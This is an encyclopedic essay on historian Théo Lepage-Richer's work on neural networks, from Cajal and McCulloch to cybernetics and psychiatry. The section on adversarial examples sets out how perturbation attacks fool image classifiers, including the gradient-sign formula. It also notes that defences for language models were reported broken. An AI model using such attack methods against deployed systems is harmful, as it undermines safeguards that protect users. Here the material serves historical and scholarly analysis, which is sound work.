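# Théo Lepage-Richer: career and work on the history of neural networks

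## Education, posts and collaborators

Théo Lepage-Richer is a media historian who works on artificial intelligence, especially neural networks, the computer models behind today's image recognisers and chatbots. These networks consist of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network's output is close to what its builders want. Neural networks are named after the nerve cells of the brain, and most of his research concerns how scientists came to accept them as a model of both brains and machines. He also writes about the Canadian government's use of artificial intelligence since the 1960s.

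Media historians used to study mainly the press, film and broadcasting. Those who study machine learning (programs that get their behaviour from data rather than hand-written rules) treat it as another technology for recording and sorting the world. They care less about how well a model performs than about where its concepts came from, who paid for it and what its builders had to assume about people to build it. Lepage-Richer told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he combines historical research with public policy analysis, according to openparliament.ca's transcript, *Evidence of meeting #89 for Human Resources, Skills and Social Development*.

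### Education and early essays

Lepage-Richer earned a BA in cultural studies at McGill University in 2013 and an MA in the same subject at Goldsmiths, University of London, in 2014, both with distinction, according to his profile at the University of Toronto Mississauga. He received a PhD in Modern Culture and Media from Brown University in 2023, with a graduate certificate in science, technology and society. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) and the society and culture branch of Quebec's research fund (FRQ-SC) funded him at Brown and again at Toronto. All three degrees are in the humanities, and his claims about neural networks are historical and philosophical.

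Between 2017 and 2019 he published four essays under his own name, on subjects not closely related to neural networks. "On Modes of Digital Embodiment" (2017) appeared in *Gnovis*, a journal run by graduate students at Georgetown University. The essay discusses digital forms of embodiment, the theorists' term for the way thought and experience depend on having a body.

The next essay, *If Madness Could Speak* (2018), is about madness and its relation to truth. Its references include nine of Plato's dialogues and both sides of a famous dispute between Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida. Foucault argued in 1961 that in the seventeenth century the mad were excluded from reason as well as confined in hospitals, and he saw a sign of this in Descartes, who dismisses the thought that he himself might be mad. Derrida replied in 1963 that Descartes does not exclude madness, since the doubt that follows,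 in which the whole world may be a deception, includes madness and goes further. Derrida also objected that anyone who sets out to let madness speak must still write the book in the language of reason, an objection that bears directly on Lepage-Richer's title.

The essay's reference list also includes studies of the demand for forensic psychiatric services in Ontario. In 2022, Lepage-Richer and six co-authors, including Marichelle Leclair and Anne Crocker, published a review on a related subject in *Crime & Delinquency*. It examines the conventions researchers use to quantify desistance, the process of giving up crime. His 2024 book also discusses psychiatry.

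Lepage-Richer published two essays in 2019. "Media After Life" appeared in *Media Fields Journal*, and "Infrastructure of Vision: Envisioning the Future through Market Devices" appeared in an issue of the journal *Computational Culture* on apps and infrastructure. On the Monoskop website, dusan lists that issue's contributors (2019, *Computational Culture, 7*). The second essay is about how market devices let people picture the future. Sociologists use "market device" for a tool, such as a pricing formula or a trading screen, that helps to make a market rather than only reporting on one.

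### The dissertation

Lepage-Richer came to neural networks through his doctoral project. His dissertation covers their history and epistemology (what researchers have counted as knowledge and why), according to *Théo Lepage-Richer*, a Brown University profile page from after his graduation. The dissertation traces the growth of a "neural imaginary" in the twentieth century, roughly a shared set of images and expectations about nerves and thought. He follows it through neurophysiology around 1900, cybernetics after the Second World War and computer science in the century's last decades.

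Cybernetics recurs throughout his work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly. A person reaching for a glass uses sight to correct the hand's path in much the same way. Cyberneticians described both with the same mathematics, which made it natural to ask whether a circuit and a brain might also have a common description.

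The dissertation also connects the making of artificial intelligence with "biopolitical management", a phrase that goes back to Foucault's account of governments that rule through the life and health of their populations. Lepage-Richer suggests that a theory of intelligence can also help determine whom institutions treat as capable of thinking and acting. To support this claim, a historian has to tie particular models of nerve cells to particular clinics, schools or policies, since similar vocabulary among engineers and administrators would not be enough.

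### Posts since 2023

After Brown, he became a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Toronto Mississauga's Institute of Communication, Culture, Information and Technology. His project there concerns the environmental politics of computing in Canada, including data extraction and the dispossession of Indigenous peoples.

He held the fellowship by 20 November 2023, when he appeared before the committee (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2023); the House of Commons list of witnesses gives his title. He still signed as a postdoctoral fellow on 4 August 2024, when he announced *Neural Networks* to a mailing list for historians of computing (Lepage-Richer, *New book*, 2024). His latest dated affiliation is in a conference abstract on machine translation in the Canadian government (Lepage-Richer, *Entre rationalisme et rationalisation*, 2025), which gives a University of Toronto Mississauga address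 but no job title. Neither his profile at the university, which still lists the 2024 book as "forthcoming", nor his publisher's undated author's note (meson press, *Théo Lepage-Richer*) shows what post he holds now.

### Co-authors and editors

Fenwick McKelvey, who co-wrote a 2022 article with Lepage-Richer about government organisation and artificial intelligence in Canada, studies communication and technology policy. LabCMO's page *Fenwick McKelvey*, from September 2023, lists him as an associate professor of communication studies at Concordia University in Montreal. McKelvey testified to the same parliamentary committee twelve days before Lepage-Richer.

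Lepage-Richer wrote the 2024 book *Neural Networks* with Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal and Lucy Suchman. Dhaliwal is a scholar of media and literature who writes on the history and theory of computing. Suchman is an anthropologist and professor emerita at Lancaster University who spent about twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. She became known there for studying people as they struggled to use a photocopier. Its designers had assumed that a user forms a plan and then carries it out step by step, as a program does. Suchman found that people improvised, and argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that they consult and revise plans as they go rather than following them like scripts. She was criticizing an approach to artificial intelligence that treated thinking as the execution of rules.

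Jonathan Roberge, a sociologist at Quebec's Institut national de la recherche scientifique, edited *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* with Michael Castelle. The collection includes Lepage-Richer's chapter on adversaries and neural networks, which appeared in 2020.

### How a neural network computes

A unit in a network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the output is

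y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where b is a constant that shifts the point at which the unit responds. A large positive weight means that an input counts strongly in favour of a response, and a negative weight means that it counts against one.

The oldest version is the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published in 1943. Its inputs and its output are either 0 or 1. In the simplest case every input has the same weight, and the unit switches on when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. Two inputs already give two basic operations of logic:

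| First input | Second input | Sum | Threshold 2 (AND) | Threshold 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

McCulloch and Pitts also allowed inhibitory inputs, which keep a unit off and so supply NOT. AND, OR and NOT are enough to build any statement of elementary logic, so a large enough net of these units can compute any such statement. The two men offered this as a theory of nervous activity, but it severely simplifies real neurons, which vary their rate of firing and respond to chemistry as well as to pulses. The 1943 net also could not learn, so somebody had to choose the connections and thresholds by hand.

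Modern networks get their weights by training. The builder feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and changes every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller. In symbols,

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w.

Here E is the error, and ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes when the weight w changes and everything else is held fixed. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and the minus sign means the weight moves in the direction that reduces the error.

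In a simple example, a unit multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.5. The input is 2, so the output is 1, but the correct output is 3. If the error is half the square of the difference, it is 2, and its rate of change with respect to the weight is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and reduces the error to 0.72. Training repeats this step over many examples.

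In a network with several layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through the units that come after it. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find each weight's share. It requires replacing the all-or-nothing threshold of 1943 with smoother functions, because a step function is flat nearly everywhere and gives no slope to follow. The procedure is entirely calculus, and few neuroscientists believe that brains literally do it. That gap between the mathematics and the biology matters a good deal to a historian who asks why the word "neural" stuck.

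### Rules against connections

Symbolic AI, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, was a rival to neural networks for much of the twentieth century. A symbolic program for diagnosing infections, for instance, holds hundreds of rules of the form "if the patient has this and this, suspect that", and a programmer can read every one. Connectionism is the view that thinking arises from many simple connected units, without storing such rules.

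The English past tense became the test case. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on pairs such as "walk" and "walked", "come" and "came". It learned to produce past tenses for verbs it had not seen, and made childlike mistakes such as "comed" along the way, though nobody had given it the rule "add -ed". In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that the childlike phase came largely from the training schedule, which started with ten common verbs and then suddenly added 410 more, most of them regular. Children's vocabularies do not grow that abruptly. The debate was about whether a network that behaves as if it followed a rule explains the behaviour or only copies it. Large language models have since shown that networks can handle grammar fluently, but not whether people do it the same way.

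### The usual history

Textbooks describe neural network research as a field that showed early promise, fell out of favor and later revived. In their account, McCulloch and Pitts proposed the idea in 1943. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network that adjusts its own weights when it makes a mistake, and newspapers predicted thinking machines. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures of symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such devices cannot do.

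The best-known limit is that a single unit cannot compute exclusive OR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For a unit with threshold θ to do so, each weight alone must reach θ, the two weights together must fall short of θ, and θ must be above zero so that the unit stays off when both inputs are 0. But if each weight is at least θ, their sum is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so no choice of weights works. A second layer solves the problem. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and a third switches on when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers add power, but they doubted that the extension would be fruitful, and in 1969 nobody had an accepted way to train the extra layers.

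In the usual account, money and talent then move to symbolic AI until 1986, when Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams show that backpropagation can train the inner layers. The account ends with deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 for the runner-up, and the rest of the field soon adopted the approach.

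Historians doubted that a proof had ended neural network research in 1969 before Lepage-Richer did. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, argued in 1996 that the research never stopped and that the story emerged later, partly because it suited both camps. Lepage-Richer objects to an earlier part of the usual history, which starts in 1943, takes the neuron as given, and from then on covers only how long machines took to become good enough. His dissertation starts around 1900, when anatomists still disagreed about whether the nervous system is made of separate cells. Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared the Nobel Prize in 1906 and contradicted each other in their lectures. When Lepage-Richer announced the 2024 book, he called its subject "the figure of the neural network", which passes between neuroscience and computing and shapes both.

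On that view, the success of neural networks in 2012 does not prove that the brain was a neural network all along. That point is fair, and the mathematics of backpropagation supports it. But a history of concepts cannot by itself explain why neural networks succeeded in 2012 and not in 1990, when the neural metaphor was just as available. Faster chips and a collection of over a million labelled photographs explain much of the difference.

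## Neural networks and knowledge as a contest with an adversary, 2020–2021

Lepage-Richer set out his own history of neural networks in "Adversariality in Machine Learning Systems", his chapter in *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*, edited by Roberge and Castelle. His publication list dates the chapter 2020, and the publisher dates it 2021. A bookseller lists the book's release date as 30 November 2020, which probably explains the difference.

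Lepage-Richer argues that neural networks, from the McCulloch–Pitts model to deep learning, share what he calls an adversarial epistemology, the idea that people gain knowledge by overcoming an assumed adversary. His claim is about what counts as knowledge, not just engineers' concerns about hackers.

According to its abstract, the chapter's argument starts with Warren McCulloch's and Norbert Wiener's concerns with the "evils of knowledge" and ends with recent research on inputs designed to fool trained networks. A reader can reconstruct the steps between them from the works Lepage-Richer cites, chiefly Wiener's popular book, McCulloch's papers and Peter Galison's history of the wartime enemy. His own account may weight these works differently.

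### Wiener's two devils

Wiener's concern came from physics. In Newtonian physics, the past completely determines the future. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener credited the American physicist Willard Gibbs with replacing that certainty by probability. Nobody can measure a system's starting state exactly, so physicists can only describe a range of possible outcomes. Disorder, or entropy, also tends to grow in any closed system, and messages generally lose order in transmission in the same way.

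Wiener called this incompleteness an evil, and he distinguished two kinds. For St Augustine, evil is only the absence of good. For the Manichaeans, a religious movement Augustine had once belonged to, evil is an independent power at war with good. Wiener turned the two doctrines into two opponents. The Manichaean devil bluffs, hides his policy and changes it when anyone starts to work it out. The Augustinian devil's policy may be very hard to work out, but he does not change it afterwards to cause more confusion.

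A chess player faces a Manichaean adversary and can lose the game through one careless move, so the result depends on the player's worst moments. Physicists face an Augustinian adversary, and their work depends on their best moments because they can fail for years before succeeding once.

Wiener put science firmly on the Augustinian side. He described research as a game against disorganization, but warned scientists not to imagine a malicious opponent. Those who guarded against a cheating nature would waste their effort "shadow-boxing with ghosts", and he blamed a detective's mentality for much of the barren research of his day. This complicates any claim that he founded adversarial epistemology. He also thought the Augustinian view was unstable and easily slid into "a covert Manichaeanism", and Lepage-Richer's thesis fits Wiener best as a history of how that change happened.

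### McCulloch and the price of certainty

McCulloch investigated the limits of knowledge by studying the brain. In *What Is a Number, That a Man May Know It*, McCulloch (1960) said that his interest had always been "to reduce epistemology to an experimental science". In *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, the historian Lily Kay also reads his work on neural nets as an epistemology shaped by its culture. Lepage-Richer therefore has good grounds for treating the early nets as a theory of knowledge.

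In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch adopted Wiener's measure of information and argued that information cannot increase as it passes through a brain or a computer. He then estimated how much a person loses. Each eye has about a hundred million receptors, and each one either fires or does not in any millisecond, so the input is a hundred million units of information per millisecond. For the output, he and Walter Pitts imagined a pianist better than any who ever lived, striking with every finger ten times a second at any of ten strengths, which came to about two units per millisecond. McCulloch called the ratio of input to output "corruption".

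Some of the loss improves reliability. As McCulloch wrote, "We pay for certainty with information." A receptor sometimes fires by accident, but a neuron that responds only when several signals arrive together filters out most accidents. If each input has a one-in-two chance of firing in a given millisecond, two fire together by chance one time in four. For a hundred inputs, the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10³⁰, and a neuron that required infinitely many signals to coincide would never fire.

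McCulloch's argument involves a limit on knowledge but no adversary. The obstacle in the calculation is noise, which makes receptors misfire without anyone intending it. The multiplication also works only if the receptors misfire independently, so an opponent who could make a hundred of them misfire together would defeat the safeguard.

### The enemy pilot

The idea of the adversary came from Wiener's war work, which the historian of physics Galison described in an interview (Najafi and Galison 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener volunteered for American war research and began to design an aid for anti-aircraft gunners. A shell took up to twenty seconds to reach a plane, so the gunner had to aim at where the plane would be, and the pilot could swerve in the meantime.

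Wiener's device recorded a plane's movements over tens of seconds, described them statistically and extrapolated from them. It started afresh with each plane, because data from one pilot predicted another pilot poorly. It never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead, which was too little to be useful in practice. Even so, Wiener and the officials who saw it were astonished that a machine seemed to have captured a man's intentions without any access to his mind.

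In the interview with Najafi, Galison distinguishes Wiener's enemy from two others of the same war, the racist caricature of the Japanese and the anonymous residents of a city far below a bomber. Wiener's enemy was rational and partly mechanical, since only the combined motion of pilot and plane mattered. Wiener soon described the Allied gunner in the same way, as a feedback device with a time lag, and later extended the description to human purpose in general. Cybernetics thus based its general model of the mind on a model of an enemy's mind, which an observer had to predict from the outside.

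Galison's 1994 article of the same title, which Lepage-Richer cites, ties the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices to this wartime origin. In the interview he calls the original experience "very deep" but adds that cybernetics spread to other uses. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, for example, used feedback to understand society, a purpose that involved no enemy.

This leaves a gap for a history of neural networks, because Wiener's predictor was a statistical device, while the McCulloch–Pitts net came from logic and physiology. The men knew each other and worked together, but their ideas could still have developed separately. The abstract describes the link cautiously, stating that the emergence of adversarial epistemology "coincides with" the cyberneticists' adoption of neural networks.

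### Adversarial examples

In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and six colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. The changes they found were too small for a person to notice. In one set of pictures, the network labeled every altered image "ostrich". They named the altered images adversarial examples and found that many of them also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

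A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Researchers had suspected that the networks were too nonlinear, meaning that their outputs bend and jump too sharply. The three authors argued that the networks were too linear. A single unit with the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is enough to show why. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. The best plan is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one. Each input then adds ε|wᵢ|, and the score moves by

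ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε Σ|wᵢ|.

With 10,000 inputs, as in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 10. With 100 inputs it moves by only 0.1, although each pixel changes by just as much. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out:

| Inputs | Shift from aligned changes | Typical shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|
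| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

Aligned changes to n inputs produce a shift √n times as large as random ones do, so their advantage grows with the number of inputs. Large networks often have smaller weights, which reduce both shifts but don't change the ratio between them. McCulloch's coincidence test protects against random errors, whereas the errors in adversarial examples are coordinated.

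For a whole network, Goodfellow and his co-authors replaced the weights with the slope of the error with respect to each input:

x′ = x + ε sign(∂E/∂x).

The attack is close to training in reverse, because it changes the input to increase the error and leaves the weights alone. In their best-known example, a network classified a slightly altered image of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. They also added altered images to the training data, which cut the error rate under attack on handwritten digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

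Many later defences worked until somebody designed an attack specifically for them. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken twelve recent defences for language models, most with success rates above 90 per cent. Machine learning researchers use the word "adversarial" both for attackers who adapt like this and for fixed weaknesses in a network, which researchers can study at leisure. In Wiener's terms, the first is the Manichaean devil and the second is the Augustinian one.

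### Does the mathematics need an enemy?

The formula for the linear case gives a maximum and does not assume an adversary. If no input changes by more than ε, the score can change by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|. It changes by that much when every input changes by ε and all the changes push the score in the same direction.

Goodfellow and his co-authors described training on altered images both as a game against an adversary and as a way to set an upper limit on the expected error from random noise. A 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, which Lepage-Richer cites, gives defence against real attackers as one reason to study robustness. Its other two reasons, testing the worst case and measuring progress towards human abilities, do not require an attacker.

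In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a different account of what the errors are. He starts from a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on adversarial images, labelled with the wrong answers those images were designed to produce. The networks then classified ordinary photographs well. The patterns that fool a network must therefore carry real information about ordinary images, even though people cannot see them. This also helps explain why one adversarial image fools many networks, since they all learn the same useful patterns.

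Buckner suggests that some of these patterns may be artifacts, which are neither noise nor features of the thing observed. A lens flare, for example, is produced by the camera but still indicates where the sun was. He allows that the patterns could instead be real features that humans can't perceive, like the differences in plumage visible to birds with a fourth type of colour receptor. To find out, he proposes tracing which design choices produce which patterns and checking whether differently built networks detect the same patterns. This is Augustinian research in Wiener's sense, and it seems to explain why a network mistook a panda for a gibbon better than any theory based on an adversary.

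A historian of ideas can reply that researchers still choose which maximum to calculate and what to call it. They could have treated these errors as a problem of numerical stability. By treating them as attacks, they introduced attackers' budgets and a distinction between "white-box" attackers, who can inspect the network's weights, and "black-box" attackers, who cannot. The choice also affects which failures get attention. Lepage-Richer cites a 2019 study by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford of predictive policing systems trained on records of unlawful police practices. Nobody attacked those systems from outside, and training them on altered inputs would not correct the records.

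That reply defends the metaphor's importance but does not show where the metaphor came from. Galison traces one term, "black box", to wartime radar work. But he also told Najafi that thousands of engineers left the war familiar with such systems, so the term could have reached machine learning by many routes. Neither the 2013 paper nor the 2014 one cites Wiener or McCulloch. Goodfellow's 2016 textbook with Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, which Lepage-Richer cites, calls cybernetics the first wave of deep learning, but it credits that wave with theories of biological learning, not with the idea of an adversary.

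Computer security is a more direct source. Its adversaries are people with something to gain, such as spammers, who reword their messages when a filter catches them. People were studying how to fool spam filters years before 2013. In *Research summary*, Galinkin (2020) describes a paper on such attacks by Battista Biggio and colleagues. He calls spam and malware detection "naturally adversarial" and says that practitioners in these fields must borrow methods from cryptography and security engineering.

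Game theory is another source, and it supports Lepage-Richer's argument more. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald treated statistical decisions as a game against nature, in which the statistician picks the rule whose worst result is least bad. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose 2017 paper made worst-case training a standard method, trace their formula to Wald. Wald drew on John von Neumann's theory of games, and Wiener used the same theory to explain why his Manichaean devil bluffs. Wiener's devil and the adversary in today's training methods would then both derive from von Neumann's theory.

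This historical connection is real, but it mostly doesn't involve neural networks. McCulloch's argument about information doesn't require an opponent, and Rosenblatt's perceptron needed only its own mistakes to learn. If Lepage-Richer counted error itself as the adversary, every system that learns by trial and error would have an adversarial epistemology, and the term would no longer explain anything particular to neural networks. On this evidence, he has found a striking resemblance between the cyberneticists and today's researchers, but the case that today's researchers inherited the idea from the cyberneticists is much weaker.

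## The 2024 book Neural Networks: race, psychiatry and who counts as intelligent

Lepage-Richer's chapter on adversaries was about researchers' beliefs. In *Neural Networks* (2024), which he wrote with Dhaliwal and Suchman, he turned to what researchers did, often to people who had little say in it. The book is about 110 pages long and has a joint introduction and one chapter by each author. Its licence lets anyone copy it for non-commercial use.

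In the introduction, Dhaliwal and colleagues ask how the picture of nerve cells as simple information-processing units became fundamental to ideas of human and machine intelligence, and why it stayed so. They are less interested in whether the picture is accurate, although they say they question that too. They look for moments when somebody drew, built or applied a neural network and could have done so differently. In 1961, for example, Frank Rosenblatt printed three different diagrams of the same perceptron. A network is also just a series of matrix multiplications, and a textbook that presented it only that way would remind few readers of a brain.

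They are also wary of a 1989 proof by Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White that a network with enough units in an inner layer can approximate almost any function as closely as one likes. Some people have taken this as a sign that networks capture the essence of any system. *Neural Networks* argues that networks are malleable rather than universal. An older result about polynomials supports this view. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, but this doesn't show that they capture the essence of every system.

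Dhaliwal's chapter is about "parascientific media", the stories, advice books and courses that surround scientific work. His main examples are the science fiction that the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal wrote in the 1880s as "Doctor Bacteria", and Coursera, the online course company that the neural network researcher Andrew Ng co-founded. He argues that both men used such media as a place to think, and that these media helped win over the public after experts had largely settled a dispute.

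Suchman compares Hinton with Gillian Einstein, a neuroscientist who worked with fourteen Somali-Canadian women to study how female genital cutting affects the whole nervous system. When brains and computers turn out to differ, Hinton calls the brain an inspiration rather than a model and continues his work. Einstein studies nerves beyond the brain, in relation to the rest of the body and the society around it.

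### One stain, two pictures of the brain

Lepage-Richer's chapter, "Neural Media", covers three episodes, starting with the dispute between Cajal and Camillo Golgi. In 1873 Golgi, an Italian physician, found that soaking thin slices of brain in potassium dichromate and then in silver nitrate turned some of the nerve cells black. He concluded that the brain was a "diffuse nervous network" of continuous fibres. Cajal used the same stain and in 1888 described "fully autonomous physiological units". His view became the neuron doctrine, which holds that the nervous system consists of separate cells.

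Lepage-Richer stresses that Golgi and Cajal saw the same structures and disagreed about what they were. Sanford Palay and George Palade did not produce the first definite images of gaps between nerve cells until 1955. Lepage-Richer therefore looks for the source of the disagreement in what each man wanted from his model. Golgi had trained in psychiatry, took his tissue from dead hospital patients and hoped to give mental illness a physical basis. Cajal wanted a material explanation of human development.

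Nobody could have seen the gaps in 1888, because they are typically about 20 nanometres wide and an ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 200. But the two men used different material. According to Scientific American's *The Father of Modern Neuroscience Discovered the Basic Unit*, researchers usually studied adult human tissue, in which the fibres were hopelessly tangled even after staining. Cajal turned to embryos, in which the fibres are shorter and simpler, so an observer has a better chance of following one to its end. His biographer Benjamin Ehrlich also traces the insight of 1888 to Cajal's frustration with the tangles in adult tissue. The book's introduction mentions Cajal's bird embryos, but Lepage-Richer doesn't consider in his chapter whether they gave Cajal better evidence.

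Other evidence had built up long before 1955. In the 1880s the Swiss anatomist Wilhelm His found that each nerve fibre in an embryo grows out of a single cell. August Forel, also Swiss, noticed that when nerve cells were injured, the decay stayed within them, whereas it might have spread through a continuous net. Around 1900 the physiologist Charles Sherrington showed that reflexes travel in one direction only, and more slowly than signals along a nerve, which makes sense if the signals have to cross junctions. In 1907 Ross Harrison kept pieces of frog embryo alive in drops of lymph and watched fibres grow from the nerve cells. These findings were easier to explain if nerve cells were separate, though none of them revealed a gap between the cells.

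The introduction credits Cajal's victory to his professional image, his international contacts and the demonstrations he gave abroad, among other things. These surely helped. But when Cajal showed his slides in Berlin in 1889, the leading anatomist Albert von Kölliker examined them and then confirmed the findings in his own laboratory, so the demonstration provided evidence as well as publicity. Golgi was not entirely wrong, since physiologists later found that some neurons pass current directly to each other through tiny channels.

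### Cajal, Cuba and the colonies

Lepage-Richer's boldest claim is that Cajal's network of cells gave Europeans who believed in racial differences in intelligence a new place to locate those supposed differences. By the late nineteenth century, he writes, microscopes had shown that human brain tissue looks much the same whoever it comes from, but nobody could yet see the network in full.

Cajal ranked people by race. He had served in Cuba as an army doctor in the 1870s, and in his memoirs he sorted the island's population into classes. He put "the native race" of subsistence farmers at the bottom, along with Africans and people of mixed descent, whom he thought suited to field labour. Creole landowners, whom he compared to pale hothouse plants, came next, followed by city-dwelling Cubans of recent European descent. He put Spaniards from Spain, like himself, at the top.

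The link to Cajal's anatomy is a lecture he gave to the Royal Society in London in 1894. He argued that the big brains of whales and elephants do not make them more intelligent, and that a large brain could even go with stupidity if its neurons were badly connected. Lepage-Richer takes him to mean the brains of "certain human groups". But the words Lepage-Richer quotes are about differences between species and within a single species, and those within a species could be between individuals rather than groups.

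Another quotation contains an error that changes its meaning. In Lepage-Richer's version, Cajal asks why one group of people is "the slave and plaything of the cosmic forces" while another drives nature. The passage from Cajal's memoirs, as reproduced in the blog post *The first and last thing required of genius* (2009), is about protoplasm, the living substance that he believed had passed through every organism since the first cell. Cajal is describing how protoplasm evolved from the plaything of these forces into the driver of nature, not comparing groups of people.

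The dates also weaken the claim that race shaped the doctrine. More than ten years passed between Cajal's return from Cuba and his first sight of Golgi's stain in 1887, and the memoirs that contain the ranking began to appear in 1901. The Swiss scientists His and Forel and the Norwegian Fridtjof Nansen had argued for separate nerve cells by 1887, and neither Switzerland nor Norway had colonies. Racial hierarchies were common among European scientists on every side of the question (Forel became a prominent eugenicist), so the one in Cajal's memoirs is weak evidence that race shaped his anatomy. The ranking also didn't depend on the doctrine, since anyone who believed in Golgi's continuous net could have claimed that the net was finer in Europeans.

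Lepage-Richer's last piece of evidence is a 1910 report on health in Spain's territories on the Gulf of Guinea. In the prologue, Cajal called the colony "a paradise for all pathogens" and proposed medical brigades to hunt down diseases as soldiers hunted "hidden enemies". Most of the tissue studies in the report concern the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, which invades the brain. Lepage-Richer argues that these studies presented the native brain as a site of contamination and so justified foreign rule on medical grounds.

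The report does show a famous scientist putting his authority behind colonial policy, but it is poor evidence about the neuron doctrine, because the methods came from the study of germs and parasites. Golgi, who rejected the doctrine, also did celebrated work on the malaria parasite. And by Lepage-Richer's own account, none of the studies looked for the differences between European and non-European nerve cells that he thinks Cajal's theory implied, though they were the obvious place to look if the theory was a tool for proving racial difference.

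On this evidence, Cajal held his racial views alongside the doctrine, but they did not shape it. Lepage-Richer is more convincing about what the doctrine made possible afterwards. Scientists could weigh brains, and the results had often contradicted people who ranked races by brain size. Nobody in 1894 could count the connections between neurons, so people could attribute any supposed difference in intelligence to those connections and nobody could disprove it.

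### McCulloch's patients

In the second episode, Lepage-Richer points out that McCulloch came to his 1943 model of the neuron from psychiatry. McCulloch began at Bellevue Hospital in New York in 1928, where he cut into the brains of cats to study the effects of injury. At Yale after 1934, he and the physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne applied small amounts of strychnine, a poison that excites nerve cells, to one part of a monkey's brain and recorded the electrical activity elsewhere. If another region responded, there was a pathway between the two. In a 1941 letter, McCulloch wrote that psychiatrists would "get nowhere with crazy people" until they understood brains in the same physical and chemical terms as kidneys.

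He then moved to the Illinois Neuropsychiatric Institute, which treated patients and did brain research in the same building. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) lists the institute's psychiatry department as an affiliation. The psychiatric setting is therefore beyond dispute, but histories that start with the logic leave it out.

Lepage-Richer goes further and says that McCulloch and Pitts "primarily" conceived of their model as an objective way to "diagnose [. . .] the organically diseased". The original sentence is about "the difficulty of diagnosing differentially the organically diseased, the hysteric and the malingerer", which McCulloch and Pitts mention to support a point about what nobody can infer from a net. Someone who sees only that an OR unit is on, for instance, cannot tell which of three combinations of inputs caused it.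 Similarly, an observer who knows the whole net and its present state can work out the next state but not the previous one. Many different nets can also produce the same behaviour. The model therefore explains why diagnosis from behaviour is hard but offers no method of diagnosis.

Other lines in the paper support Lepage-Richer better. McCulloch and Pitts claim that neurophysiology can account for "diseased mentality" with no loss of rigour. They also tell psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary", a remark he does not quote, although it supports his complaint that the model left no role for patients' own accounts. But they then admit that the nervous activity in question had until recently been beyond psychiatrists' knowledge, and they go on to list uses for the theory in neurology and mathematical biophysics.

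The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, gives a different account of the paper's purpose. Biophysicists were already doing mathematical work on neural networks in 1943, and the paper was new in using logic and computation to explain the mind. Piccinini credits it with a formalism that led to the theory of finite automata and a technique that inspired the logic design of computers. The paper's pages of theorems fit these contributions better than they fit a psychiatric aim. The two readings are compatible if psychiatry was McCulloch's motive and logic was the paper's content, but then "primarily" is too strong.

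The electroshock trial is the most disturbing part of the chapter. By the early 1940s, half of American psychiatric institutions were using electroshock but had little idea why it might work. McCulloch offered the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a funder of medical research, an explanation based on nerve signals, and in 1944 it paid for a trial. Twenty-five patients with schizophrenia received shocks three times a week over several years. That is about 150 shocks a year if treatment never paused, whereas a course today is usually six to twelve sessions under anaesthetic. McCulloch could not measure effects inside the brain, so he tested the patients' blood and urine.

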